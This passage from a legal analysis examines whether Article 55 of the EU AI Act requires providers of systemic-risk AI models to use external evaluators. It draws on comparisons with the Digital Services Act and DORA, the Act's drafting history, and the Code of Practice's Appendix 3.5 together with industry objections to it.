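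This law is a particularly close comparison for Article 55(1)(b) because its audit requirement, Article 37, appears in a section on managing "systemic risks", the same term the AI Act uses. That section sets out the platform's duties to assess and mitigate risks in Articles 34 and 35, and adds the audit as a further duty. The Omnibus, in a passage on AI systems built into large platforms, also lists risk assessment, mitigating measures and audits as separate obligations. This suggests that, in EU legislation, a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not by itself include a duty to bring in an independent checker.

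The comparison is imperfect because an audit is different from an evaluation. An auditor could examine a platform's in-house risk assessment and find it sound without running any tests of its own. Article 37 shows how the EU words a duty to have compliance checked, whereas Article 55 is about finding out what a model can do.

### External testers for banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is closer to Article 55 in this respect because it regulates the testing itself. It covers the resilience of financial firms' computer systems and requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, the financial sector's version of adversarial testing. FMA's *DORA*, published by the Austrian financial regulator, describes this as a controlled test in which a red team imitates real attackers and targets a firm's critical live systems.

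Selected firms must do such a test at least every three years, although the supervisor can change the interval, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). Under Article 26(8), as reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, a firm that uses internal testers "shall contract external testers every three tests". If it tests only every three years, it needs an external test once every nine years. Banks classed as significant under the EU's banking supervision rules can use only external testers.

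Internal testing also comes with conditions, two of which appear in ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT*. The supervisor must have verified that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test, and the supplier of intelligence about likely attackers must be external.

DORA is probably the most helpful comparison for a provider, because its legislators considered when a firm's own staff could do red teaming and set a rule for each group of firms. Article 26(8) allows internal testers, even though it begins by requiring firms to "contract testers", which sounds like hiring outsiders. If that phrase does not exclude employees, it is hard to see how the words "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" in Article 55 of the AI Act could do so alone.

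But under DORA, a firm can rely on its own testers only if the supervisor is satisfied that it has enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest. Those conditions do not apply to AI providers, but anyone judging whether a provider's internal red team was adequate could sensibly ask about both.

Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 requires independent audits of large AI developers. It shows that a legislature can explicitly impose this requirement on such companies, but it isn't evidence of what EU legislators meant two years earlier.

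### The argument from silence

The provisions differ most in whether they identify an outsider and whether they leave the company a choice.

| Provision | Outside checker | Can the company use only its own staff? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 43, biometric systems | Notified body | Only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| AI Act, Article 43, other Annex III systems | None | Yes, expressly |
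| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent auditor, at least once a year | No |
| DORA, Article 26, significant banks | External testers | No |
| DORA, Article 26, other selected firms | External testers for every third test | For the other tests, under conditions |
| AI Act, Article 55 | None named | Not stated |

The argument is that when EU legislators want a company to use an outsider, they say who the outsider is and when the company needs one. They did so in the AI Act itself, for systems they considered risky, and in two laws adopted while the Act was under negotiation, one on systemic risks and the other on red teaming. Article 55 covers systemic risks and adversarial testing but names no outsider, so on this argument the legislators did not mean to require one.

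Article 43 is the strongest part of this argument because the same legislators adopted it as part of the same Act. The other two laws came from the same institutions but different negotiators, who may have had different drafting habits. Those laws still show that suitable wording was available by 2022.

The Omnibus gives the argument some further support. In July 2026, a year after the Code of Practice had asked signatories to use outside evaluators, the legislators amended dozens of provisions of the Act. They changed Article 56, on codes, and included a paragraph in the new Article 75a that lets the AI Office appoint "independent external experts and auditors" when it supervises certain AI systems, but they left Articles 55 and 92 unchanged. This is weak evidence, because the Omnibus was meant to ease implementation through targeted changes, and a newly elected Parliament's decision not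 to amend an article is little guide to what its predecessor meant by it.

A provider's critics could also argue from what Article 55 omits. It does not say that internal control is enough, although Article 43 shows that the legislators knew how to say so. But this omission carries less weight than the lack of an express requirement for external evaluation. A company is generally free to organise its work as it likes unless the law restricts it, so the provider does not need express permission to test in-house. To impose a fine, the Commission needs a clear legal basis, including a duty that the provider has broken.

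### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes that one would expect to find a rule about testers in Article 55, which is doubtful. The Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems in several detailed articles, but it states the four duties for systemic-risk models in one short paragraph, and the legislators expected codes and harmonised standards to supply the detail. The amended Article 56(6) accordingly requires the Commission to assess whether codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55".

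Article 55 does not specify who should carry out the tests, how long they should last, how many dangers they should cover, or whether the testers should be able to try the model with its safeguards switched off. It would not be reasonable to conclude from these omissions that a provider may spend one afternoon on a single danger. In a provision this open, the legislators may simply have left missing details to others, so the omission of outside testers is weaker evidence against a duty to use them than it would be in Article 43 or in DORA.

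This does not create a duty to use outsiders. It only means that the provider cannot win by pointing to the missing words.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to every very large platform every year, however good its own risk staff are. The comparison is therefore convincing evidence that Article 55 contains no blanket rule of that kind. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim, for which recital 114 leaves room, that a particular provider could not properly evaluate a particular model without outside help.

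The legislators may have had reasons other than satisfaction with in-house testing for not expressly requiring outside testing. Notified bodies work within an established system of standards and accreditation, and Article 43(6) shows that the legislators worried about whether those bodies had enough capacity even for ordinary high-risk systems. No comparable group of accredited testers existed for the largest models in 2024. The legislators may have thought outside testing was desirable but had nobody to name, or they may have disagreed about it and left it out. They may also have considered a requirement and rejected it, which would help the provider's case far more than a gap in the text. The final Act doesn't show which of these happened, but the drafts that the institutions exchanged might.

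## What the negotiators of the Act proposed and dropped

In October 2023 the Presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments sit, suggested requiring providers of the most capable models to use outside red teams vetted by the AI Office. By the end of November its draft no longer contained that duty. The December deal required adversarial testing but did not specify who should do it. This history makes it very hard to argue that Article 55 contains a general duty to use outside testers, but it is less informative about whether a particular provider might need them.

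### Before the negotiations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. Its Article 4b would have applied the requirements for high-risk systems, once the Commission had adapted those requirements, to general-purpose AI systems that a customer could use for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment. Under Article 4b(3), providers would have assessed their own systems through the internal control procedure.

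The European Parliament adopted its version, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b covered "foundation models", the usual term at the time for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods. The article gave the involvement of independent experts as an example of such a method but did not require it. The law firm Sidley read the article the same way, writing in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that providers "may seek to rely on independent experts".

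None of the three institutions had asked for compulsory outside testing of these models when they began their closed negotiations, known as trilogues, on the day of Parliament's vote.

### A plan for vetted red-testers

That request came from Spain, which held the Presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the Council. Spain set out its ideas in a note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as several other notes. Spain suggested that every provider of a foundation model should document the results of its internal red teaming and evaluate the model with standardised protocols. Providers of "very capable" models would also need "regular external red-teaming through vetted red-testers" before releasing or retraining a model, and would send the results to the AI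 Office.

The AI Office would vet the experts and keep a register from which providers could choose. The Presidency borrowed this idea from the Digital Services Act, under which platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers". It proposed the same external red teaming for widely used general-purpose systems and suggested thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. After release, independent auditors or researchers would regularly check very capable models on behalf of the AI Office, but only for compliance with the transparency duties.

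The Presidency separated internal from external red teaming and would have required the external kind only for very capable models and widely used systems. It defined very capable models much as the Act now defines systemic-risk models, with a computing threshold that the provider could contest. The negotiators therefore had wording for requiring external red teaming of roughly the models that Article 55 now covers. Cornelia Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces parts of the final compromise to the Digital Services Act, but the negotiators did not copy that law's audit duty into Article 55.

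The Presidency described the plan as a set of potential "landing zones", "without concrete drafting proposals". It asked the governments for early feedback before the trilogue of 24 October.

In a statement of 24 October, the industry group European AI Forum (EAIF) and the German developer Aleph Alpha proposed internal red teaming, using an approach that the AI Office would develop with stakeholders.

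### The plan disappears

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that after the October trilogue, agreement seemed close on a tiered approach with stricter duties for the most capable models. On 7 November, the Council's Spanish presidency added a draft on supervision. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission would have had to use adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams" for high-impact models. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission could have delegated its audits to independent auditors or vetted red-testers.

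Akin's summary leaves it unclear whether "internal" meant the Commission's own team or the provider's. If the summary is accurate, internal and external testers had become alternatives within three weeks of the October note. Recital 114 has a similar pairing, although no document connects the two.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted a code of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. TIME quoted their call for an "innovation-friendly" approach with fewer administrative burdens. Bareis writes in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that the tiered plan they opposed included red teaming before release and independent auditing. The press reports describe a general objection to binding rules and do not show that the three governments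 singled out outside testers.

Ten days later the Presidency circulated a much lighter draft. In the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November 2023, the Presidency described its provisions as containing "only very limited obligations". Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it using standardised protocols. Providers of systemic-risk models would also have to assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, protect the model against attack and help the Commission to prepare codes of practice. The draft dropped external red teaming and any duty to conduct adversarial testing.

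Adversarial testing remained only in an annex on documentation, which required a description, "where applicable", of "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing". Today's Annex XI uses almost the same wording. The drafters chose "and/or" when the draft contained no duty of adversarial testing, so they cannot have chosen it to match Article 55. This slightly weakens the argument a provider can base on Annex XI. However, the drafters kept the phrase after adding the duty, and the final Act places it among the extra documentation items for systemic-risk models.

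Outside observers did not immediately notice the change. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, published a compromise proposal that would require providers to give approved independent auditors access to their most capable models, citing the Spanish position as its source. The Spanish Presidency had removed that kind of duty three days earlier, in a paper for restricted circulation. Accounts from that winter that credit Spain with a plan for outside checks therefore describe its October position, not the draft that went into the last trilogue.

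### The December deal and the origin of recital 114

The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023. A draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), brought back adversarial testing. Article D, the forerunner of Article 55, required providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and, in a separate point, to "conduct and document adversarial testing". Neither point specified who should do the evaluation or the testing. The article mentioned third parties only once, in a paragraph on protecting trade secrets from them.

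The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* lists model evaluation and red teaming among the duties agreed for systemic-risk models. The next day the law professor Philipp Hacker called the duties "fairly comprehensive and good", though he thought the computing threshold was too high. His summary, Hacker (2023), mentions adversarial testing but not outside testers.

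The words "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" do not appear in the 6 December draft's recitals on systemic risk and copyright. According to the Council of the European Union's note of 26 January 2024, negotiators did further technical work that month to align the recitals with the articles already agreed. The phrase therefore probably dates from January 2024, although someone could have drafted it during the trilogue.

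If the January date is right, the phrase is unlikely to have been added in exchange for dropping external red teaming from the articles, because negotiators had already reached their political agreement. It would be the officials' description of what they thought the agreed articles meant. That supports a provider who says internal testing can satisfy Article 55. It also supports the Commission's view that the choice of tester is part of the duty to evaluate, since officials mentioned that choice when explaining the duty. Parliament and the Council later adopted the recital with the rest of the Act, so its late addition does not reduce its legal status.

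Testing does not seem to have been controversial by the time the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reported that France's last two objections concerned copyright transparency and the computing threshold.

| Version | Who would test or check | Where | Were outsiders compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No rule for these models | None | No |
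| Council, December 2022 | The provider, through internal control | Article 4b, on systems with high-risk uses | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | The provider, with independent experts as an example | Article 28b | No |
| Presidency, 17 October 2023 | Vetted external red-testers, and auditors for the AI Office | Outline without draft articles | Yes, for very capable models and widely used systems |
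| Presidency, 7 November 2023 | Internal or qualified external red teams | Draft on supervision, as Akin summarised it | No |
| Presidency, 28 November 2023 | Evaluation by the provider, no tester specified | Article C; annex mentions internal and/or external testing | No |
| Trilogue draft, 6 December 2023 | Evaluation and adversarial testing by the provider, no tester specified | Article D | No |
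| Final Act, 2024 | The same, with internal or independent external testing "as appropriate" | Article 55; the phrase on testers is in recital 114 | Not expressly |

### How much weight a court would give the drafts

The Court of Justice interprets EU legislation mainly from its wording, context and purpose, and uses drafting history as an aid. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) it accepted that a provision's origins can provide information relevant to its interpretation. But in *Antonissen* (1991) it refused to use a declaration from the Council's minutes, because the wording of the provision did not refer to it. In *Denkavit* (1996) it held that intentions that governments express in the Council have no legal status unless the legislation itself expresses them, because people subject to a law must be able to rely on what it contains.

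These limits disadvantage the Commission more than a provider. The Commission could not use the October note to show that Article 55 includes external red teaming, because nothing in the article expresses that intention. A provider would use the drafts only to confirm what the wording already suggests.

*Wightman* (2018), which concerned whether the United Kingdom could revoke its notice to leave the EU, is a helpful precedent for that use. The Court observed that the drafters of the treaty's withdrawal clause had rejected amendments that would have made leaving harder, and it treated the rejection as support for its own reading. But the comments on that draft expressly gave the reason for the rejection. The AI Act papers give no reason for dropping external red teaming, and the idea never became an amendment, so it was never formally rejected.

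A court would probably accept the drafts as modest confirmation that the Act contains no general duty of external evaluation. They also weaken the reading of recital 114 that requires providers to do both internal and external testing wherever suitable, because the negotiators dropped the October plan's combination of internal and external red teaming. The drafts hardly affect the choice between the other two readings, that each provider may choose freely or that the Commission may review whether internal testing was enough for a given model. The October plan would have required outside testers for every very capable model, however good the provider's own staff, and dropping that rule fits both readings equally well.

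### Why the duty disappeared

The Presidency explained its November draft only in general terms, saying that it combined the two institutions' positions and took account of the governments' latest feedback. Neither that explanation nor the Council's summary of the final deal mentions external red teaming, so any account of why it was dropped is an inference.

The simplest explanation is that governments did not want to require outside testers. The timing fits, since the lighter draft followed the joint paper of France, Germany and Italy. The December negotiations are better evidence. After the three governments lost their argument against binding rules, the negotiators restored adversarial testing as a binding duty but did not restore the outside testers, though they could have.

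Another possibility is that the negotiators left the matter to the codes of practice. Under both the November and December drafts, the codes were to set out the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing systemic risks, a phrase that easily covers the choice of tester. The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code of Practice did address independent testing. However, the October plan included a voluntary code on risk assessment and still made external red teaming compulsory, so the Presidency had not originally regarded a code as a substitute for that requirement.

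The negotiators may also have decided that outside scrutiny was the regulator's job. Part of the October plan survived in Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But the October plan had provided for both outside testers and checks by the AI Office, and Article 92 does not require the Commission to appoint experts.

These explanations have different consequences for a company that has not signed the Code. If governments rejected the duty, or gave the task to the regulator, the company can argue that the legislators accepted in-house testing by providers. If governments left the question to the codes, the company still has no specific duty to hire outsiders, but the Commission can argue that the legislators expected compliance to address who does the testing. The negotiators may well have had several reasons, since the compromise had to satisfy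 both Parliament and governments that disagreed with one another.

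## What the Code of Practice demands, and whether it exceeds the Act

The Act's negotiators left open whether companies must use outside evaluators. A company that signs the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice commits to using them for a new model unless one of two exceptions applies, even if its own testers are excellent. This is stricter than the Act's text but does not necessarily exceed the Act, because Article 55 does not spell out what a proper evaluation involves, and a voluntary code may describe a demanding way of doing one. The companies that object would have a much stronger case if the Commission treated the Code's method as the only acceptable one.

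### Outside evaluators before release

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set out the main commitment in Appendix 3.5. In addition to its internal evaluations, a signatory must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. There are two exceptions:

- A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference.
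- A signatory may do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The commitment applies separately to each systemic risk. Signatories must consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Suppose a signatory already sells model A, which has been through the Chapter's full risk assessment, and then develops models B and C. Model B is a smaller version of A with the same safeguards, and it scores no higher than A on any relevant benchmark. The company can probably release B without outside evaluators. Model C is much better than A at finding and exploiting software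 flaws, but no more persuasive. The company needs outside evaluators for C's cyber risks, but may not need them for manipulation.

Model A qualifies as a safe reference only if it was on the market before the Chapter came out in July 2025, or if the company has completed the full assessment of A, found its risks acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. The company also needs detailed knowledge of A's design and safeguards, so in practice the company will usually compare a new model with one of its own. If A later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

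Neither exception covers cost, trade secrets or a company's confidence in its own staff. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support, but Appendix 3.5 does not exempt them. To protect trade secrets, the Chapter requires evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it. Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and suitable information security.

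The Chapter defines independence much as the AI Office does, and calls for contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect it. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to answer them. Samwald and colleagues considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission.

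The external evaluators cannot block a release. The signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable, and its report to the AI Office must describe whether and how the evaluators' input influenced that decision. It must also include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. This is much less than the certification the Act requires for some high-risk systems. It is also less than the original plan for the Code. The Decoder reported that the external assessment in the first draft, of November 2024, could also include a review of the evidence the signatory itself had collected. Appendix 3.5 requires only that external evaluators evaluate the model.

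### Access for evaluators after release

Measure 3.5 of the Chapter contains a separate commitment for models already on the market. To help it monitor the model, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators also get the models' chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning some models write out before answering), where available.

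Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory to ensure that an evaluation takes place. Under Measure 3.5, the signatory publishes selection criteria, evaluators apply, and those it accepts get access through an API, on its premises or by another suitable route. A signatory that lets anyone download its model's weights may already provide much of this access. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to Measure 3.5, but the measure has no exception for failing to find evaluators.

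The signatory also promises not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service or using their findings to threaten anyone. The signatory's disclosure procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

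### What legal weight the Code has

The Code's legal basis is Article 56 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) describes the Commission's finding as an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

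That finding does not show that the Act requires everything in the Code. The Commission was judging whether the Code adequately covered the Act's obligations, and a code that required twice as much testing as the Act would meet that standard.

In 2025 the Commission had the stronger option, under Article 56(6), of approving a code by implementing act, a type of binding decision, and giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. CSET expected in July 2025 that the Commission would adopt the Code in this way. There is no sign that it did. Under the amended system, as A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it, the Commission facilitates codes and assesses their adequacy, and makes common rules only if it finds a code inadequate. The Commission has found this Code adequate, so it has no reason to make such rules unless it changes its assessment.

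The Act did not explain "general validity", but one plausible meaning is that every provider, including those that have not signed the Code, would have had to show compliance by following the approved code. Appendix 3.5 would then have been very hard to avoid. Without general validity, the Code does not bind companies that have not signed it.

The first sentence of Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has not required signatories to show other means. However, a later sentence requires "alternative adequate means" from providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. A strict reader could argue that no code is approved without an implementing act, so even signatories must show alternative means. This argument would not help non-signatories, who would still have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

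Signing therefore gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, but the protection is incomplete. Henry Papadatos wrote in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies that follow the Code gain a "presumption of conformity". Like CSET, he overstated the benefit, since Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Chapter's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could in principle find that a signatory had followed every commitment and still evaluated a model badly.

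A company can sign some chapters and not others. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. But a company cannot sign that chapter and leave out Appendix 3.5, which covers outside evaluators. A company that objects only to outside evaluators must therefore either promise to use them or lose the benefit of the whole chapter.

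Suppose a signatory releases a model with new hacking abilities, uses no outside evaluators and never looks for any. The Commission cannot fine it for breaking its commitment alone, but the company can no longer rely on the Code to show that it evaluated the model properly. On this point, its position is similar to a non-signatory's and probably worse, because it had accepted that such a model should have outside evaluators.

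### The companies' objection

Microsoft made the legal objection in the most detail. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists two papers that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the federal economics ministry about the drafts of the Code. The papers do not name the company, so a reader could easily mistake them for the views of two different firms.

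In its earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, sent in February 2025, Microsoft objected to the proposed terms of access for evaluators. The second draft would have given them time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. Microsoft wrote that this went far beyond companies' usual practice of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. For models already released, it wanted the Code to recognise other methods, such as external research and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It did not yet argue that the Act let providers choose between internal and external testing.

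Microsoft made that argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent in April. It wrote that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not prescribe a method, and that recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". Mandatory external assessment, in its view, therefore went beyond the Act. Microsoft also argued that a mandatory rule would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit, because the science of evaluation was young, few outsiders could assess these risks, and there was no agreed way to tell a valid external test from a poor one.

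Microsoft had a good case on the wording, since the recital joins internal and external testing with "or", whereas Appendix 3.5 requires both. But Microsoft kept the words "as appropriate" in its paraphrase without explaining what limit they place on the provider's choice. The main dispute about the recital is over this phrase.

Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment before release when the model poses additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacks the internal expertise to assess those risks, and it can find qualified assessors. These three conditions are sensible, and two of them have close counterparts in the final Code.

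| Microsoft's condition for encouraging outside assessment | Counterpart in Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|
| The model poses additional risks compared with existing models | Exception for similarly safe or safer models |
| The provider lacks sufficient internal expertise | None |
| The provider can find qualified assessors | Exception after a failed search |

This does not show that Microsoft persuaded the Code's drafters. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported in March 2025 that the third draft had already narrowed the provisions on third-party evaluation. But the table shows that the two positions differ little on when outsiders are useful. The remaining disagreements are over whether a code should require or merely encourage their involvement, and whether a provider with a fully competent team needs them.

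Under Appendix 4.5 of the Chapter, signatories get independent external validation of their security measures "if internal expertise is inadequate". Appendix 3.5, which covers model evaluation, has no such condition, so it evidently calls for outside evaluators for their independence as well as their knowledge.

In a passage on copyright, Microsoft's February paper criticised the draft for treating recitals as if they were enforceable obligations. But two months later, Microsoft relied on a recital to show what providers may do. The positions are compatible, since a recital can help interpret a duty without creating one. But a company that relies on recital 114 for its freedom to choose must also accept that the recital limits this freedom to what is appropriate.

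Microsoft later signed the Code. A company can believe that a commitment exceeds what the law requires and still accept it to make compliance easier.

Meta objected to the Code more broadly and refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not name those measures or mention external evaluators in the statement, so it adds no legal argument to Microsoft's. Meta may well have meant Appendix 3.5, but it could equally have meant the copyright rules or several other parts of the Code.

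Other industry reactions were milder. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) said on the day the final Code was published that it was simpler and closer to the Act's text than before. Bitkom still wanted changes to the duties to carry out checks, which it considered very extensive but vague, but it did not object specifically to external testers.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs made the opposite complaint. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their alarm that the third draft made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They were criticising a different part of the draft, so their complaint does not rebut Microsoft's, since a code can fall short of the Act on one subject and exceed it on another.

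### The replies

#### Signing is voluntary

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, so its commitments cannot be an unlawful burden on a company that signs. Incentives to sign do not turn the Code into legislation, and a company that refuses must still comply with the Act but not with the Code.

But the reply does not fully address the companies' worry, because the Commission assesses whether a non-signatory's alternative means are adequate. If it compares every alternative with the Code line by line, the company may have to reproduce commitments it declined to make. CSET, which supported the Chapter, called it "a minimum standard of practice". That is a problem for companies that object to the Code, because they can refuse to sign and still be judged against it.

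Whether that is unlawful depends on how the Commission uses the Code. The Commission may fairly use it as evidence of what experts consider a good evaluation, and ask a company how its own method achieves a comparable result. But if it treated every departure from the Code as an infringement, it would give the Code the force of law without the necessary legal basis.

#### A code may give content to an open duty

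A code that merely repeated Article 55 would be of little use, because the article leaves so much open. Under Article 56(2), codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the measures and procedures for assessing systemic risks. The words "at least" suggest that a code may lawfully go further.

This is probably the best legal reply, but Article 56 also requires the measures on systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks. If the Chapter required outside evaluators for every minor variant of a model, a company could reasonably call it disproportionate. The exception for similarly safe models largely meets that objection. Even with the exception, the commitment is a default rule, so it can require outside evaluators where a careful regulator would have accepted internal testing.

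The other limit is that only the legislature can make some decisions. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, members of the European Parliament cited settled case law that reserves the essential rules on a subject to the legislature. The Court of Justice applied this principle in *Parliament v Council* (2012), annulling Council rules on sea border surveillance because they contained political choices that the legislature should have made.

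Microsoft or Meta could use the same principle to argue that requiring external red teaming is a political choice, not a technical detail, because the Act's negotiators considered making it compulsory in 2023 and left it out. The argument is weak against a voluntary code, which doesn't bind companies that don't sign it. It would have been a serious challenge if the Commission had given the Code general validity, and it would be one if the Commission treated Appendix 3.5 as binding on everybody.

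#### Developers should not grade their own work

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that the Code should require third-party assessment by default. They compared a provider that relies only on internal testing to someone who writes a test and then grades it. They cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, where they thought profit incentives and conflicts of interest had undermined internal assurance. They considered the danger particularly serious for AI models because assessors have so much freedom in designing tests that an internal team could choose an easy one without falsifying anything.

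On Microsoft's point that there were few qualified assessors, Soder and Oueslati agreed that the field was young but argued that a requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. Until enough of them existed, they proposed exempting any provider that could find nobody qualified within four weeks. The final Code's example of a public call lasts 20 business days, which is also four weeks.

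Their economic argument was that small European companies build products on these models but cannot make a large AI company prove that its model is safe. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, whereas a start-up usually has to accept the terms it is offered. Independent tests would give small companies information they cannot get by bargaining. But this benefit depends on the results being published, and signatories send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, not automatically to customers.

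These are good reasons to include outside evaluators in a code, but they do not show that Article 55 requires them. Soder and Oueslati cited the yearly audits of large online platforms and the checks on syringes and boilers. Their claim that the EU requires external assessments in all safety-critical industries is too sweeping, since the AI Act itself allows internal control for most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The laws they cited impose the duty expressly, which favours the companies' legal position, but the comparisons are much stronger as evidence about good policy.

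Appendix 3.5 also only partly solves the problem of self-grading. The provider still chooses the evaluators and controls their access to the model. The independence rules and the ban on examining the evaluators' tests reduce the provider's influence, but evaluators who hope to be invited back have some reason to avoid conflict with it. Papadatos welcomed the commitment as a response to concerns about companies "grading their own homework", and it does improve on purely internal testing. A company could reply that a well-protected internal team reporting to the board might be more candid than an outside firm that depends on repeat business. The Code does not treat internal testing as sufficient on its own, so this argument would not justify leaving out external evaluators.

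#### The authors worked within limits

Samwald and colleagues cited a legal basis for each commitment in the Chapter, and for the commitment on model evaluation they cited Article 55(1) and recital 114. The preamble states that the Chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, and that signatories should interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance. These passages support the view that Samwald and colleagues meant to give effect to Article 55 rather than regulate a new field.

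Citing a text does not prove that the text requires the commitment. The Chapter cites the whole of Article 55(1) without identifying words in it that call for external evaluators, and the recital it cites offers internal testing as an alternative. The Chapter does not claim that every provider must follow Appendix 3.5 to comply with the Act. It recognises that a provider might achieve equal or better safety "through alternative means" more efficiently, and that others should then consider adopting that provider's approach.

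### More specific than the Act, or outside it

Much of the argument about "going beyond the Act" mixes up two complaints. The first is that the Code is more detailed and stricter than the Act about how to perform a duty the Act already contains. The second is that the Code covers something the Act does not regulate. Companies can make either complaint, but only the second calls into question whether a measure belongs in the Code.

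One can tell them apart by asking whether a measure helps a provider do something that Article 55 requires. A measure that does is within the Act's subject, even if the provider could comply by doing less, and a measure that serves no duty in the Act is outside it. The table applies this test to the Chapter's provisions on evaluation.

| Commitment in the Chapter | Closest basis in the Act | Result |
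|---|---|---|
| Use methods such as red teaming | Article 55(1)(a), which requires adversarial testing | Largely the same duty |
| Give evaluators enough time, typically at least 20 business days | Article 55(1)(a), on protocols that reflect the state of the art | More specific |
| Use independent external evaluators as well as internal ones before release | Article 55(1)(a) and (b); recital 114, which offers external testing as an alternative | More specific and stricter |
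| Give independent evaluators access after release | Article 55(1)(b); recital 114, which mentions monitoring after release | More specific, with a weaker link to the text |
| Do not retaliate against evaluators or long delay their publications | None | Supports evaluation but adds a new obligation |

Appendix 3.5 falls within the Act's scope on this test. It concerns the evaluation of systemic-risk models, which Article 55 covers, and is meant to find risks that the provider might miss. Microsoft's objection to mandatory external assessment is therefore correct if "beyond the Act" means stricter than the Act's minimum, but not if it means that the Code should not have addressed the choice of tester at all. Recital 114 mentions that choice, so a code on how to evaluate models could hardly ignore it.

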